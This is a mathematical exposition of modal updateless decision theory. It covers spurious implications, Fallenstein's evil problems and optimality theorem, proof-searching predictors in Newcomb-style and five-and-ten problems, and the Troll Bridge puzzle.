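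The order of the search still protects the agent if the best outcome is possible. The naive agent went wrong because it found a bad outcome for taking 10 before it looked for a good one. Modal UDT looks for the best outcome first. If PA refutes an action, it also proves that the action leads to the best outcome, so a spurious implication can only make an action look too good. In the five-and-ten problem, Modal UDT first checks whether either action provably leads to 10. If taking 10 comes first in its list of actions, the first check is □(a → a), where a means "take 10", and the agent takes 10 at every stage.

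Benson-Tilsen worked out which search orders are safe. He assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and that PA proves what each action pays. For each action, his agent goes through a list of payoffs and records the first one that provably follows from taking that action. It takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The recorded payoff is always either the true one or the first on that action's list, because if PA proves that a false payoff follows, it also proves that the agent doesn't take the action, and therefore that the first payoff on the list follows too.

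With two actions and no ties, the agent chooses the worse action exactly when that action's true payoff and the first payoff on its list are both higher than the first payoff on the better action's list. In the naive five-and-ten problem, the true payoff and the first listed payoff for taking 5 are both 5, and the list for taking 10 starts with 0. Starting every action's list with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol for something higher than any payoff, prevents this mistake whatever the true payoffs are. Benson-Tilsen concludes that no other order guarantees the best result.

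That conclusion has a small exception, which arises only when there are finitely many payoffs. Suppose there are two actions, the only payoffs are 0 and 1, and the second action wins ties. The agent can safely try 0 first for the second action, as long as it tries 1 first for the first action. If the first action pays 1 and the second pays 0, the agent records both correctly. If the first pays 0 and the second pays 1, the agent takes the first action only if PA refutes both actions, which a consistent theory cannot do.

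### What the safeguard guarantees

Slepnev's account of the modal version originally claimed that spurious implications are unprovable. A commenter noticed that this isn't quite true. In the Newcomb problem with two outcomes, the agent takes one box at every stage, so PA proves that it doesn't take two. PA therefore also proves that taking two boxes gives 1,000,000, which is a spurious implication. It does no harm, because the agent already gets the best outcome. The commenter proposed a corrected claim, which we can state as follows:

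**If PA is sound, modal UDT gets the first outcome on its list, or PA proves no spurious implication about its actions.**

To prove it, suppose there is a spurious implication about action i. Then PA proves ¬Aᵢ, so it also proves Aᵢ → U₁, where U₁ is the first outcome on the list. At least one check for U₁ therefore succeeds. Let k be the first action for which PA proves Aₖ → U₁. The agent takes action k, so Aₖ is true. Since PA is sound, Aₖ → U₁ is true as well, and U₁ occurs.

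The proof makes no assumption about how the universe treats the agent, so the claim holds even if the universe contains predictors that reason about the agent. It also holds for an agent that searches for proofs in PA+n, provided that PA+n is sound and "proves" is read as "proves in PA+n". The "or" is inclusive. For example, if the agent in the two-outcome Newcomb problem considers two-boxing first, it takes two boxes at stage 0 and one box afterwards. PA then refutes neither action, and the agent still gets 1,000,000.

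The first outcome on the agent's list isn't necessarily the best available, because it may be impossible. If it is, the claim implies that there are no spurious implications at all. This is why adding 1,001,000 to the list prevented PA from proving which action the agent takes.

If PA also proves a particular outcome for every action, the agent gets the best of those outcomes. Either it gets the first outcome on the list, which nothing can beat, or there are no spurious implications. In the second case, PA proves only one outcome for each action, since proving two would prove that the agent doesn't take that action, so the first successful check is for an action with the best outcome. The five-and-ten problem and Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent both satisfy this condition.

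Without that condition, an agent can avoid every spurious implication and still choose badly. Suppose action 1 gives the good outcome if PA is consistent and the bad one if it isn't, while action 2 does the reverse. If PA is consistent, action 1 is the right choice. Modal UDT, with action 1 first in its list, does this:

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First successful check | 1 gives good | 2 gives good | 1 gives bad | 2 gives bad |
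| Action | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome | bad | bad | good | bad |

The agent takes each action at some stage, so PA refutes neither. But it takes action 2 only at stages where PA is consistent, and action 2 is bad at all of them. PA therefore proves that action 2 leads to the bad outcome. PA proves nothing about the outcome of action 1, which is bad at stage 0 and good at stage 2. The agent takes action 2 because the procedure ranks a provably bad outcome above an unknown one.

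If the agent considers action 2 first, it takes action 2 at stages 0 and 1, then switches to action 1 and gets the good outcome. An agent that searches in PA+1 also chooses correctly, whichever action it considers first, because it can rule out the inconsistency that makes action 1 look doubtful.

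## When modal UDT is optimal, and why no decision theory always is

Modal UDT chose badly when action 1 was right only if PA is consistent, and an extra axiom corrected its choice. No single axiom corrects every choice of this kind. A problem is provably extensional if it gives the same outcome to all agents that take the same action. Every modal decision theory does worse than some very simple agent on at least one provably extensional problem. But for each such problem, there is a version of modal UDT that no agent beats on that problem.

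### Evil problems

The argument that every decision theory fails on some problem comes from drnickbone, a user of the forum LessWrong. It began as a puzzle about timeless decision theory (TDT), a relative of UDT proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the puzzle, a player is offered two boxes. Before the player arrives, a predictor simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem. The first box always holds 1,000. The second holds 1,000,000 if the simulated agent took only the second box, and nothing otherwise.

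A player that runs TDT reasons that its choice will match the simulated one, so it takes one box and gets 1,000,000. Any other player can follow the TDT player's reasoning, conclude that the second box is full, and take both boxes for 1,001,000.

The predictor never examines the player, though it seems to discriminate against TDT. The boxes hold the same amounts for everyone, so two players that take the same boxes leave with the same money. drnickbone contrasts this with a predictor that empties the second box whenever it detects a TDT player, which would plainly be unfair.

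The predictor has to simulate one particular theory. If it simulated the player and rewarded only a choice different from the simulated one, every player would fail, and no theory would do worse than another. The formula for the good outcome would be ¬(a ↔ a), which is equivalent to ⊥.

Fallenstein turned the argument into a theorem about modal decision theories. Let T be any theory with at least two actions and two levels of outcome. For two lists of action variables a and b, write a ↔ b for the claim that they agree in every place. An "evil" problem gives the best outcome to agents that differ from T and the second-best to agents that match it:

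```
F₁(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b)             best outcome
F₂(a, b) = (a ↔ b)              second-best outcome
F₃(a, b), ..., Fₙ(a, b) = ⊥     never occur
```

In F(a, b), a stands for the player and b for what T does. Fallenstein fills in b by using the fixed point theorem to find closed formulas B such that Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F(B, B)) for every action i. The evil problem is then P(a) = F(a, B).

The fixed point turns out to be easy to compute. B ↔ B is a tautology, so F(B, B) is provably equivalent to the list ⊥, ⊤, ⊥, ..., ⊥. Substituting this list into T gives

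```
Bᵢ = Tᵢ(⊥, ⊤, ⊥, ..., ⊥)
```

So B is simply what T does in a universe that gives everyone the second-best outcome.

P is a proper decision problem, because exactly one of ¬(a ↔ B) and a ↔ B is true. It is provably extensional, because the variables a occur only outside boxes. B may contain boxes, but it contains no variables.

We still need to check what happens when T itself plays. If B fills the slot, the outcomes are P(B) = F(B, B), and GL proves Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(B)) by the choice of B. B and P(B) are therefore the unique joint solution of T and P. In this solution, the best outcome is ⊥ and the second-best is ⊤, so T gets the second-best outcome at every stage.

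An agent that gets the best outcome is easy to write down. It takes action 1 if B₁ is false and action 2 if B₁ is true, so it never agrees with B. An agent that always takes one fixed action also succeeds, as long as T doesn't actually take that action.

T cannot avoid this result by reasoning better, because a modal decision theory receives only the formulas for the outcomes after the slot has been filled. Here, T receives the same formulas as it would from a universe in which no choice matters.

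We can work this out for modal UDT in PA, with two actions and two outcomes. In the universe ⊥, ⊤, its first two checks reduce to □¬a₁ and □¬a₂, and its third always succeeds:

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check: □¬a₁ | true | false | false |
| Second check: □¬a₂ | true | true | false |
| Third check: □(a₁ → ⊤) | true | true | true |
| Action | 1 | 2 | 1 |

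Modal UDT takes action 1, so it gets the bad outcome in its evil problem, while an agent that takes action 2 without any reasoning gets the good one.

### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein also proved that for every provably extensional problem P, there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome that any modal agent can get on P. PA+φ is PA with φ as an extra axiom, and □(φ → ψ) expresses that ψ is provable in it, just as for PA+n. Kenny Easwaran, Fallenstein and Nate Soares had already proved a version for searches with bounded proof length.

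To construct φ, let Cᵢ be the constant agent that always takes action i. Its list of formulas has ⊤ in place i and ⊥ everywhere else. Putting Cᵢ into the slot makes every outcome formula closed, and exactly one of them is true. Let f(i) be the number of that outcome. Then φ states the outcome of every constant agent:

```
φ = P_f(1)(C₁) ∧ P_f(2)(C₂) ∧ ... ∧ P_f(m)(Cₘ)
```

Every modal agent actually takes some action i. By extensionality, the agent gets the same outcome as Cᵢ, so no agent can do better than the best of f(1), ..., f(m). Call this best outcome b, and let k be the first action that leads to it.

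Now let A be the agent that results when modal UDT, searching in PA+φ, plays P, and let U = P(A) be its universe. PA+φ proves each of these lines:

```
1.  Aₖ → (A ↔ Cₖ)                   exactly one action occurs
2.  (A ↔ Cₖ) → (P(A) ↔ P(Cₖ))       provable extensionality
3.  P_b(Cₖ)                         part of φ
4.  Aₖ → P_b(A)                     from 1, 2 and 3
5.  Aₖ → U_b                        because U = P(A)
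```

Line 5 is one of the implications that modal UDT checks, so its search stops there or earlier. Suppose the search stops at the check for action i and outcome j. Then the agent takes action i, and PA+φ proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ. Since PA+φ proves only truths, outcome j occurs. The search goes from the best outcome to the worst, so j is at least as good as b. No agent gets anything better than b, so j is b.

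### What the proof needs

The final step requires soundness, not just consistency, because the implication the agent acts on has to be true. By Gödel's second theorem, PA remains consistent after we add the false axiom □⊥, which states that PA is inconsistent. Consider an agent that searches for proofs in this theory, in the problem where action 1 is right if PA is consistent and action 2 is right otherwise. The agent considers only stage 0, the one stage at which the axiom holds. Action 2 is right at that stage, so the agent takes it and gets the bad outcome.

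The proof uses extensionality in two ways. First, it makes the constant agents a fair standard for other agents, which requires only that agents who actually take the same action get the same outcome. Second, it justifies line 2, which requires more because the agent's theory must prove this about the agent itself. Without line 2, the axiom φ would describe what constant agents get but imply nothing about modal UDT. Line 2 can fail in a universe that predicts its agent by searching for proofs.

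The lists must also be exclusive and exhaustive. If an agent could take two actions at once, "the agent takes action k" would not determine whether its other action formulas are true, and line 1 would fail. If two outcomes could occur together, f would not assign a single outcome to each action, and proving that a good outcome occurs would not rule out a bad one.

Line 3 of the proof uses only one fact from φ, that action k leads to outcome b. The soundness of the theory covers the other actions, so the agent doesn't need a complete table of actions and outcomes.

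### Matching a competitor

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger theorem, which Paul Christiano suggested. Let T be any modal decision theory and P any provably extensional problem. If φ is true, and PA+φ proves which action T takes on P and which outcome it gets, then modal UDT searching in PA+φ does at least as well on P as T.

Only line 3 of the proof changes. Suppose PA+φ proves that T takes action k and gets outcome j. By extensionality, it also proves that the constant agent Cₖ gets outcome j. The remaining lines then give Aₖ → Uⱼ, so the search stops at outcome j or a better one. Fallenstein's theorem is the case in which T always takes the best action. PA already proves which action such a T takes, and adding φ lets it prove the outcome.

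Both halves of the condition matter. In the problem about the consistency of PA, consider an agent that takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. PA proves that this agent gets the good outcome, since the agent chooses correctly in either case, but PA doesn't prove which action the agent takes. The proof therefore doesn't help modal UDT in PA, which gets the bad outcome when action 1 is first in its list.

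### Why consistency axioms are enough

So far, the formula φ has depended on the problem, and it may just state which action is best. A comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* credits Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff with removing this dependence. The axiom φ can always be ¬□ⁿ⊥ for a large enough n, so the agent can search for proofs in one of the theories PA+n.

This follows from how closed formulas settle, since the formulas P_f(i)(Cᵢ) that make up φ are closed. If the boxes in P are nested d deep, the boxes in these formulas are nested at most d deep, because filling the slot with ⊤ and ⊥ adds no boxes. Each formula is therefore true from stage d on, so PA+d proves φ, and n = d is sufficient.

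Any larger n also works, since PA+n proves everything that PA+d does and is sound if PA is. The depth refers to P written as a formula using only the variables a. If we describe P by circular definitions, we have to either solve them before counting boxes or use the number of different boxed formulas as a bound on when the values settle.

Modal UDT in PA+d is optimal on every provably extensional problem whose boxes are nested at most d deep. A single agent covers all of these problems for a given number of actions and outcomes. For Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, and for the five-and-ten problem, d is 0, so PA is enough.

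The comment called the fact about closed formulas an unpublished folk theorem, and a later note adds that the logician George Boolos had already proved it. According to the same note, Fallenstein verified that the optimality result should also hold for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

### Rewarding one action if PA is consistent

The problem about the consistency of PA shows the axiom at work. Its formulas are

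```
P₁(a) = (a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (¬a₁ ∧ □⊥)     good
P₂(a) = (a₁ ∧ □⊥) ∨ (¬a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥)     bad
```

The variable a₁ occurs only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. The constant agent that takes action 1 gets the good outcome exactly when ¬□⊥ holds, and the one that takes action 2 gets the bad outcome under the same condition. Both halves of Fallenstein's φ are therefore ¬□⊥, the axiom that PA+1 adds to PA. The depth bound also gives n = 1.

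Modal UDT in PA, with action 1 first in its list, takes action 2 here and gets the bad outcome. The values of its four checks show why:

| Check | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 gives good | true | false | false | false |
| Action 2 gives good | true | true | false | false |
| Action 1 gives bad | true | true | true | false |
| Action 2 gives bad | true | true | true | true |

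From stage 3 on, only the last check succeeds.

Fallenstein once remarked in an aside that modal UDT would be unable to prove any implication from an action to an outcome in this example, and so would take its default action. The table shows that PA does prove one such implication, "action 2 gives bad", and that the agent acts on it, so changing the default would make no difference. If the agent considers action 2 first, PA proves "action 1 gives good" instead, and the agent chooses correctly. The remark's main point, that an agent that searches in PA can do badly on this problem, is still correct.

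In PA+1, a check succeeds at a given stage if its implication holds at every earlier stage except stage 0:

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 and later |
|---|---|---|
| First successful check | action 1 gives good | action 1 gives good |
| Action | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome | bad | good |

The bad outcome at stage 0 no longer counts against action 1, so the first check succeeds at every stage. The agent takes action 1 and gets the good outcome.

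*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* analyses a close variant. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 always pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. If A means that it takes action 1, its definition is

```
A ↔ □(A → ¬□⊥)
```

At stage 0 the box is true, so A is true, but ¬□⊥ is false. The implication therefore fails there, and A is false from stage 1 on. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although action 1 would yield 10. PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

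*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* explains that the proof reasons backwards from the action to its cause. If the agent takes action 1, its search must have succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 pays 10. PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, since it can verify that the search succeeded. PA therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA must then be inconsistent, so action 1 pays 0. Each step is valid, but the conclusion is about the only circumstances in which this agent would take action 1, and those are not the actual ones.

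If the same agent searches in PA+1, the definition becomes A ↔ □(¬□⊥ → (A → ¬□⊥)). The formula inside the box is now a tautology, so A is ⊤ and the agent gets 10.

### The order of the quantifiers

The two theorems are compatible because they choose the problem and the agent in a different order:

```
for every theory T, there is a problem P on which T fails
for every problem P, there is an n such that modal UDT in PA+n is optimal on P
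```

The optimality theorem allows n to depend on the problem. Each version of modal UDT uses one fixed n, and the evil problem for that version needs a larger one, so no single n is enough for every problem.

We can follow this in the two-action case. In the universe ⊥, ⊤, modal UDT in PA+n takes action 1 at every stage except n + 1, where it takes action 2. In its evil problem, action 2 is therefore right at every stage except n + 1. Tracing different versions of modal UDT through these problems, always with action 1 first, gives:

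| Theory searched | Evil problem for PA | Evil problem for PA+1 | Evil problem for PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | bad | bad | bad |
| PA+1 | good | bad | bad |
| PA+2 | good | good | bad |
| PA+3 | good | good | good |

More generally, modal UDT in PA+k gets the good outcome on the evil problem for PA+n exactly when k is greater than n. The formula for "true at every stage except n + 1" has boxes nested n + 2 deep, so the depth bound gives PA+(n + 2), although PA+(n + 1) is enough.

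An agent could also search for proofs in PA plus all the axioms ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on. This theory is sound if PA is, and it proves the required φ for every provably extensional modal problem. PA proves every arithmetical instance of a theorem of GL, so provable extensionality applies to any arithmetical sentences in the slot, and the five-line proof still works. This one agent is therefore optimal on all such problems.

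This agent doesn't contradict Fallenstein's impossibility result, because it isn't a modal decision theory. "There is an n such that PA+n proves ψ" quantifies over n, and no single modal formula expresses it. An evil problem for this agent would have to contain a formula for the agent's action, and no modal formula is provably equivalent to that action. If one were, the evil problem would be a modal problem on which the agent both fails and is optimal, which is impossible. In a language that can describe the agent, Fallenstein's construction produces an evil problem for it too.

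### Who supplies n

One can object that the optimality theorem gives the agent the answer in advance. This is true of Fallenstein's original φ, which states what every action leads to. The axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ contains no information about the problem, but somebody still has to pick n, and picking it well requires knowing how deep the problem is. Modal UDT can't measure this depth, since it never receives the problem with its slot empty. A person who has the formula for P can count the boxes, but can also evaluate P for each constant agent and find the best action directly.

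The theorem shows that once PA+n proves what the constant agents get, modal UDT can apply that information without any further axiom about its own behaviour or its place in the universe. Because the result depends on those proofs, it does not provide a method for choosing well in an unknown universe.

In the comments on Fallenstein's construction, one participant argued that evil problems don't reveal a flaw in the losing theory either. In the case under discussion, a causal decision theorist beats a UDT agent. To find the right action, the winner has to work out what the UDT agent does, so it must think for strictly longer, and its better result is unsurprising. The UDT agent could do equally well if someone told it what its competitor decides, so on this argument the competitor knows more but isn't wiser. The participant had earlier proposed judging UDT by whether it can match a competitor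 whose decision it knows, which is the idea behind Christiano's version of the theorem.

This reply applies to agents that calculate what the victim will do, but not to the constant agent that always takes action 2 and beats modal UDT in PA without calculating anything. That agent succeeds because its action happens to suit the problem, and it would fail if the rewards were reversed. PA proves which action it takes but not that the action succeeds, so the condition in Christiano's version isn't met.

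Fallenstein distinguishes two senses of "better". The optimality theorem compares an agent with others that could take its place. We could instead ask whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. The victim of an evil problem would not have, because its simulated choice would have changed too. By that standard the victim makes no mistake, even though a different agent gets more.

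The participant who defended UDT also suggested that an agent might avoid the problem if it could choose at random without the universe observing the result. Fallenstein replied that drnickbone had already covered this case. In that problem, a predictor calculates how likely a TDT agent is to take each of ten boxes, then puts 1,000,000 in the least likely one, or in the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. The TDT agent does best by taking each box with probability 1/10, which puts the money in box 1 and gives the agent a 10% chance of winning. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1. With N boxes, no theory can give its own least likely choice a probability above 1/N.

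## Universes that predict the agent instead of running it

The optimality theorem covers universes that run the agent. It doesn't cover predictors that search for proofs about the agent, whose formulas mention its action inside a box. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Marcello Herreshoff, found that two very simple universes of this kind defeat every modal decision theory. In both, a is true if the agent takes action 1 and false if it takes action 2:

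```
V:  good ↔ □a        PA proves that the agent takes action 1
W:  good ↔ □¬a       PA proves that the agent takes action 2
```

An agent that always takes action 1 gets the good outcome in V, and one that always takes action 2 gets it in W, but no modal decision theory T gets it in both.

In LaVictoire's proof, let A say that T takes action 1 in V, and let B say that T takes action 1 in W. If PA is inconsistent, every box in T is true, so T's action can't depend on which universe it is in:

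```
1.  □⊥ → (A ↔ B)            every box in T is true
2.  (A ∧ ¬B) → ¬□⊥          from 1
3.  □(A ∧ ¬B) → □¬□⊥        from 2, by necessitation and distribution
4.  □¬□⊥ → □⊥               Gödel's second theorem, proved within PA
5.  ¬□⊥ → ¬(□A ∧ □¬B)       from 3 and 4
```

The good outcome occurs in V if □A is true and in W if □¬B is true. Since PA is consistent, line 5 implies that □A and □¬B are not both true.

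The proof is short if we use stages. At stage 0, T takes the same action in both universes. Whichever action that is, either □¬B or □A is false from stage 1 on.

An evil problem has to be built for one particular theory, whereas V and W stay the same for all of them. They also defeat the weaker guarantee of the optimality theorem, which lets us choose the axiom after seeing the problem. At stage 0 every search succeeds, so modal UDT takes the first action on its list, whatever theory it searches. If that is action 1, no added axiom can get it the good outcome in W. With PA as its theory, this happens:

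| Modal UDT in W | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| □¬a | true | false | false |
| Outcome | good | bad | bad |

The agent does take action 2, as W demands, but PA can't prove it.

UDT was meant to handle predictors that reason about an agent's program without running it, as in many versions of Newcomb's problem. This is a reason not to dismiss V and W as unfair, even though they treat agents differently when those agents take the same action. LaVictoire described the problems covered by the optimality theorem as "truly one-player" and disliked the name "modal UDT", because the agent fails at something an updateless theory should do.

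### Predictors with stronger axioms

The conflict between V and W arises at stage 0, and a predictor searching in PA+M ignores stages 0 to M − 1. A comment on LaVictoire's result therefore suggested that an agent could win both universes if the predictors used PA+100. The agent would do one thing if its proof search succeeded and another if it failed. With more than two actions, there would be one universe for each action, and the number an agent could win would depend on M.

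Checking the formulas stage by stage shows that this doesn't work as stated. The good outcome in V now has the formula □(¬□ᴹ⊥ → a), which is true at stage n if the agent takes action 1 at every stage from M to n − 1. When n is at most M, there are no stages in that range, so the formula is true whatever the agent does. The same holds in W, so both universes give the good outcome at stages 0 to M. A decision theory's action at stage M depends only on the universe at earlier stages, so the theory takes the same action in both universes at stage M. But V requires action 1 there and W requires action 2. A theory can therefore win only one of these universes, for every M and any number of actions.

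The suggestion does work if the universes offer different prizes. Suppose there are N actions and N universes, and universe i gives prize i if PA+1 proves that the agent takes action i, and nothing otherwise. Consider a theory that takes the first action i for which PA proves that prize i occurs, or action 1 if there is no such proof. At stage 0 every box is true, so the theory takes action 1 in every universe, but universe i still gives prize i. From stage 1 on, the theory therefore takes action i in universe i. PA+1 proves this, so the theory wins all N prizes. If the predictors used PA, stage 0 would count as well, and the theory could win only one prize.

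Stronger axioms don't guarantee a correct prediction either. LaVictoire conjectured that PA+m can predict an agent that makes fewer than m proof searches, at least in simple universes. His conjecture concerned "escalating" modal UDT, which uses PA+n for its nth search. It is false, and ordinary modal UDT in PA is enough to show how such predictions fail. Suppose that action 2 always pays 5, while action 1 pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise. With action 1 first in the agent's list, the stages are:

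| | Stages 0 to 100 | Stage 101 | Stage 102 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA+100 proves "the agent takes action 2" | true | false | false |
| Action | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Payoff | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The agent actually takes action 2. But PA+100 proves only what holds at every stage from 100 on, and at stages 100 and 101 the agent takes action 1. The escalating version has the same effect on the predictor.

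This is consistent with the fact that PA+d settles every closed formula whose boxes are nested d deep, because the agent's action depends on a universe that contains "PA+100 proves", a formula with 101 nested boxes. A stronger predictor adds more nested boxes to the universe, which also makes the agent's action harder to predict.

A predictor could avoid this by using PA+Π₁, which adds to PA every true statement of the form "every number has property P", where a finite calculation can check P for any given number. "No number encodes a proof of φ" has this form, so whenever one of the agent's searches fails, PA+Π₁ proves that it fails. No algorithm can list the axioms of PA+Π₁, and no modal formula expresses provability in it.

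### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

Suppose that Omega, the usual name for the predictor in Newcomb's problem, fills the second box exactly when PA proves that the agent takes only that box. If a now means "takes one box", the payoffs have these formulas:

```
1,001,000      ¬a ∧ □a
1,000,000       a ∧ □a
1,000          ¬a ∧ ¬□a
0               a ∧ ¬□a
```

An agent that always takes one box gets 1,000,000, because PA proves that it does. Modal UDT in PA, with one-boxing first in its list, does this:

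| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First successful check | one box gives 1,001,000 | two boxes give 1,001,000 | two boxes give 1,001,000 | one box gives 1,000,000 | none |
| Action | one box | two boxes | two boxes | one box | default |
| Second box | full | full | empty | empty | empty |
| Payoff | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 or 1,000 |

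By stage 4, each action has occurred with two different payoffs. PA therefore proves no payoff for either action, so every check fails and the agent takes its default action. It gets 0 if the default is to take one box and 1,000 if the default is to take both.

Fallenstein and Soares discovered the mistake in their whiteboard proof when their Haskell evaluator showed that the agent takes its default action. They then proved this result by hand.

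The result depends on the order in which the agent considers its actions. If two-boxing comes first, the agent takes both boxes at stages 0 and 1, then one box from stage 2 on. PA proves that one-boxing gives 0 and proves no payoff for two-boxing. Since modal UDT prefers any provable outcome to an unknown one, it takes one box and gets 0, whatever its default action is.

Omega leaves the second box empty for modal UDT whichever action it checks first, and using a stronger theory PA+n doesn't change this. Suppose PA proved that the agent takes one box. Then PA+n would prove that taking both gives 1,001,000, because it could refute the premise that the agent takes both. Only the check for "one box gives 1,001,000" could come earlier, and it succeeds only if PA+n proves that the agent doesn't take one box. If PA+n is sound, that check fails, so the agent takes both boxes, contradicting what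 PA proved. PA therefore can't prove that the agent takes one box. The safeguard that keeps modal UDT from acting on spurious implications also prevents Omega from predicting its action.

The Newcomb agent with a fixed target of 1,000,000 does better. It takes one box if PA proves that it gets at least that much, and otherwise takes both. The payoff is at least 1,000,000 exactly when the second box is full, so the agent's definition becomes A ↔ □□A, whose solution is ⊤. PA proves that this agent takes one box, so the agent gets 1,000,000. It succeeds because it never checks whether two-boxing would pay more.

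### A five-and-ten problem with a predictor

In Newcomb's problem, modal UDT at least fails to prove what its actions lead to. Fallenstein found a problem in which it proves an outcome for each action and still chooses the wrong one. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it pays 0:

```
P₁(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁      10
P₂(a) = a₂               5
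P₃(a) = a₁ ∧ □¬a₁        0
```

If an agent takes action 1, a sound theory can't prove that it doesn't, so the payoff of 0 can't actually occur. Action 1 is therefore the right choice. An agent that always takes it gets 10, while modal UDT takes action 2 and gets 5.

Let A₁ and A₂ be the formulas for modal UDT's action in this universe, and U₁, U₂ and U₃ the formulas for the three payoffs. Fallenstein uses Löb's theorem to show that if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it doesn't:

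```
1.  □(A₁ → □¬A₁) → □(A₁ → U₃)           because U₃ is A₁ ∧ □¬A₁
2.  □(A₂ → U₂)                          because U₂ is A₂
3.  A₁ → (□(A₁ → U₁) ∨ □(A₁ → U₂))      from 2 and the search order
4.  □(A₁ → U₃) → (A₁ → □¬A₁)            from 3
5.  □(A₁ → □¬A₁) → (A₁ → □¬A₁)          from 1 and 4
6.  A₁ → □¬A₁                           from 5, by Löb's theorem
```

Line 3 holds because the search ends no later than the check for "action 2 pays 5". If the agent takes action 1, an earlier check must have succeeded, either for "action 1 pays 10" or for "action 1 pays 5". Line 4 uses the fact that only one payoff can occur. If PA proves that action 1 pays 0 and also that it pays something else, PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1.

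Line 6 implies A₁ → U₃, so PA proves that action 1 pays 0. If the agent really took action 1, PA would prove the falsehood that it doesn't. The agent therefore takes action 2. The stages show where the pessimistic implication comes from:

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First successful check | action 1 pays 10 | action 2 pays 10 | action 2 pays 5 |
| Action | 1 | 2 | 2 |
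| □¬a₁ | true | false | false |
| Payoff | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The agent takes action 1 only at stage 0, where PA is inconsistent and proves that the agent doesn't take it. From stage 1 on, the condition for the payoff of 0 fails, but the agent never takes action 1 there, so those stages don't affect the implication.

Whether a stronger theory helps depends on the order in which the agent lists its actions. If action 1 comes first and the agent searches in PA+1, the search ignores stage 0, so the agent takes action 1 at every stage and gets 10. If action 2 comes first, no PA+n helps. The agent takes action 2 at stages 0 to n, so at stage n + 1 PA still proves that the agent does not take action 1. The agent then takes action 1 at that stage, gets 0, and takes action 2 at every later stage.

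Fallenstein pointed out that stronger versions of modal UDT face a similar problem. If the predictor searches in PA+m, with m larger than the number of searches the agent makes, escalating modal UDT also takes action 2. PA+m proves that it does, so this time the prediction is correct, but an agent that always takes action 1 still does better. This goes against the rest of LaVictoire's conjecture, which concerned how well the escalating agent does when PA+m can predict it.

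### Troll Bridge

The same kind of reasoning can occur without a predictor. The agent in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* also refuses an action that would yield 10, in a universe where the payoff depends only on the action and on whether PA is consistent. The counterexample targets Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that, roughly, the real consequences of an action are those with short proofs. If the agent's search has a length limit, PA has a short proof that action 1 yields 0. PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent and finding that it takes action 2, but that proof must be longer than the limit, so the shorter proof gives the wrong payoff.

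*Troll Bridge* retells this result of Sam Eisenstat's as a story. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay where it is for 0. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. An agent that searches in PA understandably stays put, since it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. Oddly, though, it does prove that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. As in the original version, an agent that searches in PA+1 crosses safely.

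In Eisenstat's probabilistic version, the agent's refusal to cross is harder to justify. The agent assigns probability 0 to everything its logic refutes, and it follows a chicken rule that makes it cross if crossing has probability 0. Otherwise it chooses the action with the higher expected payoff and stays put in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing has a payoff of −10. If it crosses anyway, expected payoff can't be the reason, so it must be following the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up. So if the agent can prove that crossing has a payoff of −10, it does. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing has a payoff of −10. It stays put even if the payoff from an explosion is only −0.000001, because it treats the explosion as certain rather than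 as a risk to weigh.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the proof-based agent's reasoning was sane, since only an inconsistent theory could prove that crossing is safe. The reply compares this reasoning to that of a chess player who assumes that only a mad player would make a certain move, and so expects the rest of the game to go badly after it. Such a player may reject a good move just because it looks mad. The player should work out the move's consequences before judging whether it is mad. On this view, the agent is wrong to expect the explosion, even if a cautious agent should stay off the bridge.

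### Logical and physical counterfactuals

The optimality theorem compares an agent's result with what another agent would have got in its place, which is a physical counterfactual. A logical counterfactual is about what the same agent would have got by acting differently. The victim of an evil problem fails by the physical standard but not by the logical one. According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, Easwaran, Fallenstein and Soares considered both kinds before proving their first optimality result. They chose the physical kind because it seemed easier to analyse, although the logical kind seems closer to what matters.

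*Third-person counterfactuals* calls an agent and universe fully informative if PA doesn't refute any action and proves that each one implies a particular outcome. Modal UDT always chooses the best action in such a pair, if we judge each action by the outcome PA proves for it. Its search can't find anything better than the best of these outcomes, and it stops when it reaches that one. If a pair isn't fully informative, some action has no proven outcome or more than one, which is a sign that the agent may choose badly.

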